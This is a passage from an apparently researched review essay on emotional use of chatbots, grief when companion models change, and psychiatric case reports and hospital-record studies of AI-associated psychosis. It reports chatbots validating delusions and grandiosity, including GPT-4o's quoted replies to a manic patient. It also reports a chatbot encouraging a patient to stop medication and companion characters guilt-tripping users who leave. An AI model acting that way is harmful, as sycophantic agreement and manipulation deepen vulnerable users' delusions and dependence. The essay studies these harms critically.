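Software scored the replies for the first two columns of percentages. In those scores, failures on emotional reliance fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%. The clinicians' ratings showed a reduction of 42%. The two reductions are not exactly comparable, because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o rather than the earlier GPT-5. Even so, the clinicians' figures are safer to rely on, because OpenAI trained the model towards much the same standards that the software applied. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also built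 the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary conversations.

A later fix uses memory to protect users. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for the task now writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. In tests that spanned several conversations, the share of safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the 39% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%.

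The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so unreliable notes are still a problem. They also cover only suicide, self-harm and violence, so a man who is slowly coming to believe that his chatbot is conscious, or that he remembers a window, would not trigger one.

Nicholls and colleagues thought the most promising repair was to change how a chatbot corrects itself. Claude, and sometimes GPT-5.2, told Lee that the earlier replies had been a mistake and apologised before directing him to other people. Admitting fault seems wise, because an abrupt change of tone might feel like betrayal to somebody who has trusted the chatbot for weeks. But nobody has yet compared the two approaches with real users. OpenAI's results also don't show what happened to users, because they count acceptable replies and not people who slept, saw a doctor or stopped believing.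 OpenAI could start to find out by giving the next such update to a randomly chosen half of its users first and comparing how many in each half still show signs of crisis a month later.

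## What users report: surveys, interviews, and grief when a chatbot changes

OpenAI's figures are counts of acceptable replies, so they don't measure how people felt when they read them or what they did next. Users can describe both, but those who answer surveys or post in forums are rarely typical, and they can't know how they would have fared without the chatbot.

### How common emotional use is

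*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues, in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had done so. Both figures are shares of AI users, not of all adults. A poll cited in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) asked a slightly different question and found that 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

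The higher rate among severely distressed users might suggest that chatbots make people worse, but distress is also an obvious reason to look for support. Suppose that 10% of AI users are severely distressed, and that 48% of them and 30% of everyone else use AI for support. These figures are invented to fit Hadar Shoval and colleagues' results. Among 1,000 AI users:

- 318 use AI for support, and 48 of them (15%) are severely distressed
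- 682 do not, and 52 of them (8%) are severely distressed

In this example, severe distress is twice as common among people who use AI for support, even though the chatbot has not affected anyone.

The same problem affects a result from August 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. They may have sought support because their wellbeing was already low. Researchers can partly separate the two directions by questioning the same people repeatedly to see which changes first. The 12-month study that found effects in both directions did this with more than 2,000 adults, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app company.

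### Replika users before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team led by Aalto University in Finland, tried to get closer to cause and effect by using posts on the discussion site Reddit. They looked for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025. They then compared each person's Reddit posts from the year before their first post or comment in any Replika forum with those from the year after.

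The study had three comparison groups: people active in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people active in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people from general forums who had not posted about AI. A statistical model used each person's earlier posts to estimate how likely that person was to be a Replika user, and the researchers compared people with similar estimates. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. The researchers then calculated a *difference in differences*:

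effect = (change among Replika users) − (change among comparison users)

The subtraction removes any stable difference between the groups, for example if Replika users had always been lonelier.

Software classified posts as lonely, depressed or suicidal if they resembled posts from Reddit forums on those subjects. In a difference-in-differences analysis, all three increased among Replika users relative to every comparison group. The relative increase was about half a percentage point of posts for loneliness and 0.6 to 1.4 points for suicidal thoughts. Replika users also wrote more about relationships with others.

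The paper describes these results as increases, but its table of average changes gives a different impression. The table does not state its units. The figures are too large to be shares of posts, so they are probably relative changes:

| Language in posts | Replika users | Users of other chatbots | Voice assistant users | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +3% | −43% | −47% | −30% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | −19% | −10% | −17% |
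| Depression | +8% | +3% | +18% | −4% |

If this reading is right, Replika users wrote about loneliness almost as often as before, while the comparison groups wrote about it much less. The matching could have caused this difference. To find people who resembled Replika users, the researchers had to pick comparison users who had written an unusual amount about loneliness that year. Some of them were probably going through a difficult time and would have returned to their normal level whatever software they used, which would make the result weak evidence about Replika's effects.

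Other features of the study could also exaggerate the harm. The researchers collected each person's whole Reddit history, apparently including posts in the Replika forums, where people naturally discuss loneliness and relationships. The search also began a month before Replika removed a feature that many users valued, so some of the distress may have been about the removal. And many people try a companion chatbot just after something has gone wrong, and matching on the previous year's posts can't account for an event that recent. The interviewees often described turning to one during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an article from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology.

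The article calls the study one of the first causal examinations of its kind, but the paper says it cannot establish true causality. The study is reasonable evidence that Replika users who post on Reddit often write about distress, but weak evidence that Replika caused that distress.

### What users say they gain and lose

The same researchers interviewed 18 American adults who used AI companions. A widowed man whose conversations with a friend kept trailing off practised with a character who resembled the friend, and found that this put his thoughts in order. Another man, who had lost his girlfriend, talked to a celebrity character whose positive attitude reminded him of hers. Several interviewees valued being able to talk at any hour to something that did not judge them.

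One young woman described both benefit and harm. When she told Replika about some of her bad decisions, it advised her to take more time instead of rushing, and she felt she had learned something about herself and changed for the better. The advice may be useful, but it would suit almost anyone who had made bad decisions. She also said she no longer saw much need for friends because Replika was enough. When she tried to put people first, it never really worked, and she ended up in bed chatting with Replika.

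One woman found that a reply could feel too personal and force her to relive earlier experiences. The window sentence might do roughly the same to the man in the invented case. Another interviewee was hurt by a reply that advised them to reach out to more people when they had nobody to reach out to.

Larger surveys also record benefits. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of student Replika users in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot. The support had evidently not cured their loneliness, but they might have been lonelier without it.

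Recruitment affects these accounts in both directions. The Aalto team found its interviewees through social media, including Replika and Character.AI groups, whose members are likely to be enthusiasts. Such groups probably don't include people who used a chatbot for a difficult month and then no longer needed it, or people who disliked it and deleted it after a day.

### Teenagers and a shared past

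Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied posts about chatbots that appear to be by teenagers. They filtered 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities by keyword, had a language model pick out those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. The ages are guesses based on clues such as mentions of exams and parents, and the researchers paraphrased the quotations to protect the writers.

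They propose that a companion chatbot comes to feel like a partner in a relationship because it responds to what the user has just written, seems to have a history with the user, and has a personality that makes it seem like somebody. They call this apparent history a "shared past", and it helps explain why users were so upset by deleted chats and forgetful characters. One teenager kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten. Others copied old conversations into new accounts so that they could continue with the same characters.

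These users were doing much of the remembering themselves, which may help explain why their accounts differ from the randomised trials, where adding a memory feature did not make people feel closer to a chatbot. A history that someone has spent months writing and repairing may matter more to them than a summary the software made after a few assigned conversations. But the forum posts can't show whether this is true, because teenagers who were already attached had the most reason to repair the history.

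One user sometimes remembered an event and could not tell whether it had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. This is a rare description of memory confusion from everyday chatbot use, but it is a single anonymous account and the user noticed the problem, so it does not show a false memory. People normally know that role-play is fiction while they are writing it. If they can later forget where a role-play scene came from, the same could happen with a scene that a chatbot presents as part of their past.

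Some users felt responsible for a chatbot even though they knew it was artificial. Some characters acted upset when a user was about to leave. One teenager knew the chatbot was not real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it. Others described giving up sleep and schoolwork, and one had a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable.

Users also reported clear benefits. One found it less awkward to try out different pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings. Some could describe panic through a character when they could not explain it directly. When age restrictions came in, one user complained of losing an app that had helped them manage their mental health.

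The researchers counted 1,553 posts about chatbots as an always available source of support and 1,730 about guilt, stigma, schoolwork and other problems, with some posts in both groups. These numbers don't show how common either experience is among teenagers, because the keyword filter favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, and the researchers told the language model to prioritise quotations about dependence and difficulty stopping. Even with this selection, support appeared nearly as often as problems.

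### Looking back on a delusional spiral

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Stanford interviewed nine people who believed they had been through a delusional spiral. Many had started with practical tasks, such as creative work, and drifted into emotional support, role-play or grand joint projects. As the chatbot praised their ideas, some came to treat it as an intellectual authority. Several concluded it was alive or conscious, and some formed romantic attachments they had not been looking for.

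Interview participants reported consequences that chat logs often miss, including lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. Some publicised work they had done with the chatbot, contacted outsiders about it or tried to patent it. These steps could make the belief harder to give up, since a person who has announced a discovery to colleagues has more to lose by admitting it is nonsense.

As with the chat logs, a sample of nine volunteers can't show how often spirals occur. The volunteers were also describing past events. Someone who has recovered from a delusion has good reason to look for its cause, and media reports offer a ready explanation in which the chatbot led and the user followed. Researchers can use message-level data to check who raised an idea first. Interviews are better for explaining why the user found it convincing, as long as the user didn't learn that explanation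 afterwards.

### When a company changes the chatbot

A chatbot software update can serve as a *natural experiment*, an event outside users' control that lets researchers compare what happened before and after. By contrast, users choose when to start using a chatbot, often at a bad time in their lives.

The best-studied case began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of risks to minors. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. Replika removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, and companions that had returned their users' advances now answered with lines such as "let's change the subject". Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February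 restore their old companions.

The researchers analysed 12,793 posts from January and February. The number of posts rose from 93 a day before the update to 374 a day after it, and the share that software classified as negative rose from about 25% to 38%. No such rise occurred in the same months of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the season and a general dislike of updates are unlikely explanations. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, so a good deal of the anger came from customers who had lost something they had paid for.

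A later study in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2026) covers this update and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. As Boles reports, De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed an attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health.

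The share of Replika posts that were negative clearly rose after the update. Both studies found that it reached 38%, but one found a starting level of 25% and the other 13%. That gap must come from differences in the choice of posts, dates or software, and it makes the increase look nearly twice as large in the second study.

Given their timing, the two updates very likely caused the surge in distress on the forums. But the forum posts can't show how many users were upset. The earlier study found 3,784 people posting about Replika in those two months, or about one in 660 of the roughly 2.5 million active users that De Freitas and colleagues say the app had then. People who were indifferent to the change had little reason to write about it, and some who were badly hurt may have stayed silent.

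Such losses also occur with chatbots that aren't sold as companions, as when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports on Huiqian Lai's analysis of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, in which users mourned the model much as people mourn a dead friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option after the protests, then scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026. It also tried to give newer models the same warmth, but some users told Semafor that these models did not communicate in the same way.

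One user, a 45-year-old single mother called Abbey, considered herself married to a ChatGPT companion named Lucian. According to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, she was working with a human therapist to cut her time with the chatbot from 15 hours a day to eight.

*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who try to keep a companion recognisable by writing standing instructions for its behaviour or moving it to another company's chatbot. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum post, summarises MIT Media Lab research on five online communities. The researchers concluded that distress depended less on the technical change than on how users interpreted it. Users who believed that the company had altered or imprisoned their real companion could get stuck trying to bring it back.

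### How much grief is there?

De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things, including Replika, had ceased to exist. They measured mourning by asking whether participants would mourn each loss and whether life would have less meaning. On a scale from 0 to 100, mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Participants expected to be just as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing Replika, but to mourn Replika more. This suggests that they were not simply using "mourn" as a strong word for annoyance.

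How companions rank among users' human relationships is less clear than the paper's abstract implies. In a separate survey of 101 Replika users from Reddit, participants felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. They also felt no closer to colleagues than to apps and brands, so they were probably more solitary than most people.

The team then ran an experiment with 320 users of various AI companions. Those told to imagine that an update had made their companion cold scored 51 for mourning, versus 8 for those told that nothing had changed. When the company in the story also let users return to the old version, mourning after the cold update fell to 39. In another experiment, with 302 users, one imaginary update let the companion be in love with over 600 other users at once. Most participants agreed that this version was technically more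 capable, but their average mourning score was 40.

Random assignment shows that the imagined changes caused the different answers. However, the answers are predictions, and people often overestimate how badly a loss will affect them. The benefit of being able to go back also seems to conflict with the MIT finding about people who get stuck. The findings may differ because people stop searching for the old companion when a button brings it back, but keep searching when they hear a rumour that the old model still exists somewhere.

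Forum posts record reactions to a real loss, but software can easily misclassify them. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 connected it with losing the companion completely. Counting every "sad" post as grief over a complete loss would therefore overstate that grief by a factor of about 2.5. The data stop at the end of February 2023, before Replika restored the old companions, so they can't show whether users recovered afterward.

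None of these studies used a clinical assessment or followed the same people for months. Doctors distinguish ordinary grief from a prolonged disorder largely by how long it lasts and how much it disrupts a person's life. The studies therefore show that some people grieve for a chatbot, but not that the grief makes them ill. The loss may be much worse for some users, especially if the chatbot was their main support. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) warns that such losses will become more frequent as regulators require protections for vulnerable users. These protections can themselves harm vulnerable users if companies introduce them suddenly.

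### Attachment, addiction or neither

In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues object to the terms "attachment" and "addiction", which researchers often use for these bonds and for heavy use. They examined 12 studies of social robots and chatbots and concluded, Dolan reports, that people can form meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

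Psychologists call a bond an attachment, rather than just affection, when a person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them for comfort in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Behavioural addiction requires a loss of control, with use crowding out other parts of life or continuing despite real harm.

Other researchers see a closer resemblance to addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use within a behavioural addiction framework. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the reactions to Replika's 2023 update to withdrawal, but notes that they may not amount to a diagnosis. Neuroscience News describes an analysis of hundreds of accounts from users that found all six standard components of addiction,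 including conflict with work or relationships and failed attempts to quit. This does not show that many individuals have all six, since different components may appear in different people's accounts.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, quotes one definition of AI addiction as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. A researcher who uses this definition will find attachment in every case of addiction, because attachment is part of the definition. In a survey of 123 Replika users cited by *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, those who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. This pattern could indicate addiction, or it could mean that users miss something they value.

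Impram and Szabo's review is right about the evidence for attachment in the strict sense, because nobody has shown that all four parts of attachment occur together in the same users. Each part has some support, but it comes from different people in different studies. Abbey wanted to be near Lucian for most of the day, and many users turn to chatbots for comfort. The UK trial, which was randomised, measured separation distress, though with a single question. The teenager who practised with a chatbot before approaching a crush may have been using it as a secure base.

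The review also has weaknesses. It interprets a small, non-exhaustive set of studies instead of combining their results statistically. The selection had to be reconstructed because the records of the original search were lost. The search ended in 2025, too early to include the *Nature Human Behaviour* study. More importantly, a lack of proof that chatbots cause addiction does not rule it out. Abbey's attempt to get down to eight hours a day sounds very much like a struggle for control, whether or not addiction is the right word for it.

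Researchers could also distinguish grief from withdrawal by testing whether a substitute helps. A person in withdrawal should get some relief from any similar source, while a grieving person misses someone in particular. Several users in these studies rejected substitutes. One teenager could have recreated a character on another service but felt that it would not be the same companion, and GPT-4o's admirers complained about newer models that OpenAI had designed to be warm. These reactions favour grief but are not decisive, since gamblers can also have a favourite machine.

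The label matters because it suggests who should act. If the problem is addiction, a clinician might help the user cut down. If it is grief, the sudden stop caused the pain, and users need notice and time to say goodbye. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* adds that distress may be a normal response to losing a source of support, and partly a matter of consumer protection. Someone like Abbey may need both a therapist to help her reduce her hours and a company that does not remove the chatbot before she is ready.

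## Clinical case reports and lawsuits

Unlike researchers who study forum posts, psychiatrists can examine heavy chatbot users, question their families and sometimes read the chats. They have begun to describe patients with *AI-associated psychosis*, meaning psychotic symptoms that began or worsened during heavy chatbot use. The term is a descriptive label, not a diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and in these reports it mostly takes the form of delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite strong evidence against them.

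### A dead brother and a door that did not lock

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms. A. She took an antidepressant for depression and anxiety and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had never had psychosis or mania. She had worked with language models and understood how they operate. After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly for everyday tasks and partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find.

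During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something." It added that a door was "just waiting for you to knock again in the right rhythm".

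The door, like the window in the invented case, is a metaphor that presupposes something nobody could check. Ms. A was looking for an actual way in, though a rested reader might take the metaphor for a sentimental line about grief. The phrase "the right rhythm" gave her a reason to keep trying when nothing happened.

Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She returned to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and instructed it to give her therapy. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed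 she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She recovered after three days in hospital, on the same antipsychotic as before.

To check whether a drug caused a side effect, doctors see whether the symptom stops when the patient comes off the drug and returns when the patient resumes it. Ms. A's relapse is not a clean test of this kind because she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep. Her ChatGPT had meanwhile been upgraded to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the second delusion arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. The relapse therefore suggests that she could become ill without a sycophantic chatbot.

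Pierre and colleagues still conclude from the chat logs that ChatGPT helped form the first delusion. Their conclusion is compatible with the view of Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist not involved in the case, who told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

### A patient who asked ChatGPT about mania

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He used ketamine and psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, a few times a year. He had gambling debts and stress at work, and had lost a parent a few years earlier. At a recreational event he took a large amount of psilocybin with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He came to believe that his brain had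 been rewired and perfected, and he talked at length with GPT-4o to make sense of the experience.

He later gave his doctors a transcript of the chat, which continued until he was in the emergency department. ChatGPT sensibly told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it mostly went along with him. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it congratulated him on finishing "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether its answers were correct, it cited neuroscience, what it had "observed" in him and "a deep care for you".

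He also asked what mania was. ChatGPT replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and presented his question as evidence that he still had some. The same reasoning would reassure anyone who asked about mania, and he was manic at the time. Once he was in hospital, ChatGPT told him that his "inner awakening" could look like mania to people who lacked the full context.

The patient refused the antipsychotic olanzapine in the emergency department and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced him. This refusal is the possible harm in this case that is easiest to connect with ChatGPT, because the connection does not depend on what caused his mania. But he might have refused anyway. He later turned down a sedative on the ward, and during a second hospital stay, after his care plan had restricted chatbots, he stopped olanzapine against medical advice.

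The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had receded. He was still mildly manic when he moved to a private hospital, where he spent six weeks and recovered even though he stopped taking the medication. He was diagnosed with a drug-induced manic episode, and Shah and Morrin consider drugs a more likely cause than the chatbot. The ban on ChatGPT may have helped, but he was also off drugs, sleeping again and, at first, taking olanzapine.

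After recovering, he put the same prompt to a different model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This is only partly reassuring, because the second model may not have had a week of grandiose conversation as context. GPT-4o gave much safer replies to the simulated user "Lee" when it had no conversation history.

### A 13-year-old who asked about past lives

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a fast heartbeat and a low fever. She also had delusions of grandeur, believed that other people could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

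When one user's parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that somebody she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. It could have had no evidence for either claim. She later recalled, "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it," and described it as "like a replacement friend".

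Fever and confusion can be signs of a brain infection or another physical illness that causes psychosis, so doctors admitted her to a children's ward for extensive tests. They found no underlying physical cause, though she probably had a virus and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her manic symptoms disappeared over three weeks of intensive treatment at home with olanzapine and, briefly, a sedative. About two months after she first became ill, she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

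That diagnosis is the strongest alternative explanation. She had a family history of mood disorder and had already had anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts. She was lonely and had faced bullying, romantic rejection and pressure at school. She might have become manic that year without a chatbot, perhaps with different delusions. The report is a short conference abstract that includes none of the chatbot's messages and does not name the product, so readers cannot judge how strongly it encouraged her or whether it was playing a character she had asked for.

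All three patients had hardly slept. Lost sleep can trigger mania, so a chatbot that is available all night could harm a vulnerable person by keeping them awake, even if its replies were faultless. But mania also makes people sleep less and talk more, so the long nights of chatting may have been an early symptom.

### What single cases can establish

Karthik Sarma, one of Ms. A's doctors, suggests that chatbot use might be a symptom of psychosis, just as a patient becoming manic might take a lot of showers without the showers causing the mania. Sarma describes two other possibilities in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Chatbot use might bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it might make an illness start sooner or become more severe in someone already predisposed to it.

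Case reports can show that delusions and intensive chatbot use occurred together, and which came first. With a transcript, they can also show that a chatbot endorsed a particular belief. They cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, and coincidences are bound to be common. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, which is close to common estimates. Among 800 million ChatGPT users, that would be 200,000 people a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If one in 20 of them were using it heavily at the time, doctors could find 10,000 cases a year in which psychosis began during heavy use.

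The content of a delusion is weak evidence of its cause. People have had delusions about radio, television and satellites, and Pierre and colleagues accept that some AI delusions may simply reflect how common the technology has become. They argue that Ms. A's case is different because ChatGPT, unlike a television, replied to her ideas and built on them.

A case report can be more persuasive when doctors can test part of its explanation. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic and spent most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. According to the summary in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), he called the chatbot Noah, and it supported his fear that "all chemicals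 are poisons" and encouraged him not to take his medication. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, which suggests that the drug had seemed ineffective because he was not taking it. His doctors also educated him about his illness and helped him rebuild contact with other people, so the injection may not fully explain his improvement. His recovery does not show that the chatbot gave him the idea of stopping his medication.

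### The amplification spiral

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose a mechanism that could connect these cases. In an "amplification spiral", a chatbot mirrors the user's language, tailors its content to the user's ideas and history, and agrees. The user responds with more of the same, and the chatbot builds on that too.

The evidence for mirrored language is good but limited. Augustin and colleagues cite a study in which 16 language models continued existing dialogues and adapted the length of their replies and their use of small grammatical words to the other speaker. In another study, of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted mostly at the start, while users gradually shifted some of their wording towards the chatbot's. A word can also influence a reply through an irrelevant association. When asked to complete a sentence about the job of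 a man who likes yellow, GPT-4o made him a school bus driver. Ms. A's request for "magical realism energy" would probably have a similar but much larger effect. None of these studies measured whether mirroring makes a false belief more convincing.

Augustin and colleagues call the tailored content "hyperpersonalized generation", and their evidence that it feeds delusions comes mostly from press reports. One concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old American who asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It purported to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Agreement alone would not have produced these details, which drew on his life and fears. The case is an example of what a chatbot can do, but it does not show how much personalisation adds. In Google DeepMind's trial, personalisation did not clearly make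 people more likely to accept impossible suggestions, though that chatbot had instructions not to speculate.

Of the proposed explanations, sycophancy has the best support. Augustin and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their beliefs, and other work in which models became more sycophantic when users stated beliefs confidently and in the first person. These effects could reinforce each other, since a user who becomes more certain would write more confidently and receive more agreement. Simulated conversations also suggest that sycophancy can drive delusions, but simulated users can only become deluded in the way their programmers specified.

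Nobody has shown that the three features combine as the theory requires. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, mirroring alone raised people's confidence in a false idea by 2 points, personalisation by 3 and agreement by 5. If the effects added up, a chatbot with all three features would raise it by 10. A spiral should produce more than that, and the gap should widen as the conversation continues. Researchers could test this with a harmless false belief by randomly assigning people to eight versions of the chatbot, one for each combination of features.

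Augustin and colleagues call their proposal a hypothesis and acknowledge that it does not explain why most users stay well. They also reject a literal comparison with *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusion, because a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. Ms. A's relapse is hard to explain with their theory because she became deluded again while using a model that encouraged her much less, so the spiral is at most one route to such an illness.

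### Counting cases in hospital records

Two studies of psychiatric records provide the total number of patients among whom these cases occurred, which researchers need to estimate how common the cases are.

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients, according to Fortune (2026). They searched for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients, PsyPost reports. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients, about one in 1,400 of those screened. Worsening delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases. Aarhus University's *New research* also lists suicidal thoughts and eating disorders among the most common consequences.

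In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 73 patients who had a psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI. Chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.

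Bergson and colleagues divide the 28 cases by the 215,712 patients who received mental health care, which gives a rate of 0.013%, or about one in 7,700. The Danish rate is about five times higher, but it includes every kind of harm. Counting only the 11 patients whose delusions worsened lowers it to about 0.02%, or one in 4,900.

The Vanderbilt percentage is 28 cases out of 215,712 mental health patients. Bergson and colleagues describe it as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but only the 28 cases had to meet that condition. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among patients with psychosis would be 28 in about 10,800, or one in 385. Bergson and colleagues also write that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users, but the two numbers differ by a factor of five and measure different things, so they neither support nor contradict each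 other.

Both studies could find a case only if a clinician had learned about the chatbot and written it down. If clinicians recorded one relevant case in ten, the true rates would be ten times as high. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, suspects that there are many more cases than the known ones. Aarhus University reports that such notes became more frequent over time, but wider use of chatbots and greater awareness among clinicians would both produce that trend, whether or not chatbots became more dangerous. The notes may also overstate harm, because a note that a chatbot made somebody worse may just record what a worried relative believed.

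At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients (61%) whose psychosis apparently worsened with chatbot use were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those with unrelated use and 29% of those with delusions about AI alone. Bergson and colleagues infer that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Record-keeping could explain part of the difference, because doctors usually ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic, and patients who have been in treatment for years have had more appointments at which to mention unrelated chatbot use.

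People having a first psychotic episode may already have had other psychiatric problems. Sixteen of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The researchers classified 18 cases as a chatbot worsening existing symptoms and only three as a chatbot bringing on new symptoms in a healthy person. This fits Sarma's third possibility best, though the raters judged from brief notes, using categories that nobody has clinically validated.

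Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 interactions entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers about 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put 16 interactions in it. But ChatGPT's audience grew enormously over those years, and the notes mention ChatGPT in only 15 cases. The excess is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was to blame.

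Østergaard advises caution for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The studies cannot establish cause, but the advice is reasonable because most patients lose little by avoiding long emotional conversations with a chatbot. Sarma and colleagues have planned a study with Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether symptoms are usually recorded before or after heavy chatbot use begins.

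### The October 2026 headlines

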